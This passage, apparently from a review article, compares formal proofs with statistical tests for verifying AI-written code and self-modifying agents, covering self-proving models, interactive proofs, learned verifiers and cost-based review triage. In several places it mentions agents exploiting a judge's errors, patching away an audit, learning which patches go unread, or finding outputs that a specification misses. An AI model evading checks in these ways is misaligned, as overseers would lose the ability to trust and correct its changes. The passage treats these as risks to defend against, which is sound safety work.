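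Writing specifications was much harder for the models of early 2026. GPT-5.5 wrote an acceptable specification for 48.31% of VeriContest problems, but wrote the specification, program and proof together for only 5.29%. Vempaty and colleagues' system, using Claude Opus 4.7, produced 1,316 programs that were fully verified and passed hidden tests. Only 40.7% passed all the benchmark's checks, which include tests of the specification. So developers now need a statistical substitute mainly for properties that nobody has managed to specify, and much less often because a proof takes too much work.

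### Models that prove their own answers

A self-proving model, as Amit and colleagues define it, gives an answer and then tries to convince a verifier that the answer is right. The verifier is a fixed program that people have written and analysed. Two separate guarantees apply:

> For inputs drawn from D: Pr[the verifier accepts the model's answer] ≥ β
>
> For every input, every wrong answer and every prover: Pr[the verifier accepts] ≤ s

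The model learns to achieve β, an average over a distribution of inputs. Developers estimate β with a held-out test, and a shift in the inputs can lower it. The limit *s* comes from a mathematical analysis of the verifier and holds even for a prover that has unlimited computing power and knows the verifier's code.

Amit and colleagues tested the idea on a small transformer that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers up to 10,000. For 12 and 18, the model should answer 6 and supply the numbers −1 and 1. The verifier checks that 6 divides both 12 and 18, and that

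> −1 × 12 + 1 × 18 = 6

Any number that divides both 12 and 18 must also divide this sum, so no common divisor can be larger than 6. A wrong answer can't pass, whatever numbers come with it, so *s* is zero.

| Training | Correct answers | Correct answers with an accepted proof |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 99.8% | – |
| Imitating valid proofs | 98.8% | 60.3% |
| The same, then rewarding accepted proofs | 98.9% | 78.3% |
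| Imitating proofs with intermediate steps | 98.6% | 96.0% |

Out of 1,000 questions, the ordinary model gets about two wrong, and a user can't tell which. The best self-proving model gets 14 wrong, but the verifier accepts 960 answers and all of them are right. It rejects the other 40, which are the 14 wrong answers and 26 correct ones without a valid proof, so the model's mistakes leave the user with missing answers rather than wrong ones. If the questions became harder, more answers would lack a proof, but the verifier would still reject the wrong ones.

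This approach resembles Leroy's use of an untrusted compiler with a validator that has been proved correct, except that the model also supplies evidence that makes checking easier. It removes the danger that the model will learn to exploit the judge's mistakes in training, because a sound verifier never accepts a wrong answer.

Interactive proofs usually have an *s* above zero. Shu and colleagues describe one for showing that two networks of points and lines have different structures. In each round, the verifier secretly picks one network, shuffles its labels and asks the prover which one it was. If the structures are the same, the prover can only guess, so it passes 23 rounds with probability 2^−23 (about one in eight million). An agent with a million attempts could still have up to a 12% chance of a false acceptance, but 20 more rounds would make that chance about a million times smaller.

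Amit and colleagues' method needs a separate model for each skill and a formal definition of a correct answer. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) extends interactive proofs to computations that consult human judgment. Its protocols work if the final result stays the same when a small fraction of the human answers change. The verifier can then check a sample, and the number of human judgments it needs depends mainly on that fraction rather than on the length of the work. This suits an overall assessment of a long document, but not the claim that a contract contains no ruinous clause, because changing one answer could reverse the result.

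A verifier can also be learned. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* starts with a finite list of candidate verifiers, at least one of which is perfect. The method discards any candidate that rejects a known correct proof, and accepts a new proof only if all the remaining candidates accept it. The perfect verifier is never discarded, so no faulty proof is accepted. The learned verifier may reject correct proofs, but it does so less often on average as the number of examples grows. If developers aren't sure that the list contains a perfect verifier, they lose the guarantee against faulty proofs and have only an error rate for the learned verifier.

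### Combining proofs with tests

A proof would be useful for protecting the random audit described earlier, because the audit's guarantee fails if an installed patch can disable the audit. Developers could specify once that no patch may change the audit's code, records or random draws, and require a proof of this for every patch. The audit would still cover mistakes that nobody specified but a person would recognise. Amin's design protects its gate in a related way, by allowing changes to the gate only through another gate one level up.

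The specification also needs to be tested. One method, Post2Exe, turns a postcondition into a program and checks that it accepts correct outputs and rejects incorrect ones. The function that returned 0 for [5, 3, 7] would fail this test. If developers drew 300 wrong outputs at random and the specification rejected all of them, they could be 95% confident that it misses at most about 1% of such outputs. That is again an average, and an agent searching for acceptable patches may find the wrong outputs that the specification misses.

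Serbanuta and colleagues validated 658 of their 1,007 restated specifications on test cases and relied on reviews by an AI agent for most of the rest. In one group of 134, the agent reviewed a sample of 20 and found no errors. If the sample was random and the agent missed nothing, up to 17 of the 134 could still be wrong at 95% confidence. The group was small enough to review in full, which would have removed this uncertainty. The reviews also compared each specification with the benchmark's original, so they couldn't reveal mistakes in the original.

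Error rates can also help decide where to spend money on checking. In a second run, Serbanuta and colleagues let GPT-6 Luna, a low-cost model, try every theorem first, then gave Opus 5.5 the ones it failed to prove. Luna proved 1,146 and Opus the other 179, at a recorded cost of $643 instead of $1,792. Using the weaker model didn't lower the standard of proof, because both models' proofs had to pass the same check.

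Without a sound checker, developers have to ration expensive reviews by risk. A review that reliably catches errors is worth its cost if

> chance that the patch is wrong × damage if it is > cost of the review

If the error rate is 1% and a review costs $200, it isn't worth reviewing a patch to a menu label when a mistake would do $500 of damage, but it is worth reviewing a patch to a permission check when a mistake could do $1 million of damage. Random audits should still include some menu label patches, since otherwise an agent could learn which patches nobody reads.

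A second model's opinion can sometimes help estimate the first factor. *Trust but Verify* (2026) had one language model question another and used the questioner's verdicts to separate reliable answers from unreliable ones. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions, the verdicts were close to chance because the questioner lacked the necessary knowledge. This kind of triage may therefore fail on the patches that most need an expert.

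### Should every self-modification require a proof?

In 1998, Bertolino and Strigini described a "perfectionist" camp, which wanted convincing evidence that critical software has no defects, and a "statistical" camp, which wanted failure rates from realistic tests. Most industry standards followed the perfectionist camp, but Bertolino and Strigini saw a use for both kinds of evidence.

Schmidhuber's design for a self-modifying system requires a proof before every change, while Yudkowsky argued for requiring proof only where a mistake could be catastrophic. Amin wants changes to come with proofs now that language models can write them. Anthropic's verification team argues for proofs of ordinary software too, because AI can find and exploit bugs so easily that the standard defences no longer suffice. Lorica, after talking to Lean's creator, Leo de Moura, suggests that proofs could also speed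 up AI coding. For example, an agent could rewrite a compression program to run faster, as long as it can still prove that decompression recovers the original data.

On the other side, Steinhardt doubted that statistical methods were inherently weaker than proofs, Wu and colleagues built their gate on tests, and Kang and Kim argue that mathematics alone can't settle claims about the world. Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a verification company, still favour proofs in *The proof is in the spec* (2026), but they warn that a checked proof covers only its own model and specification. They think the bottleneck has moved from writing proofs to choosing what to prove.

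The results from 2026 support the first group on cost and the second on scope. Requiring a proof that each patch preserves the agent's file limits and doesn't alter its audit now seems reasonable, at least for code of modest size. Requiring a proof that each patch is an improvement would still block nearly all useful changes, and a faster prover wouldn't help, because nobody knows how to state "improvement" as a theorem.
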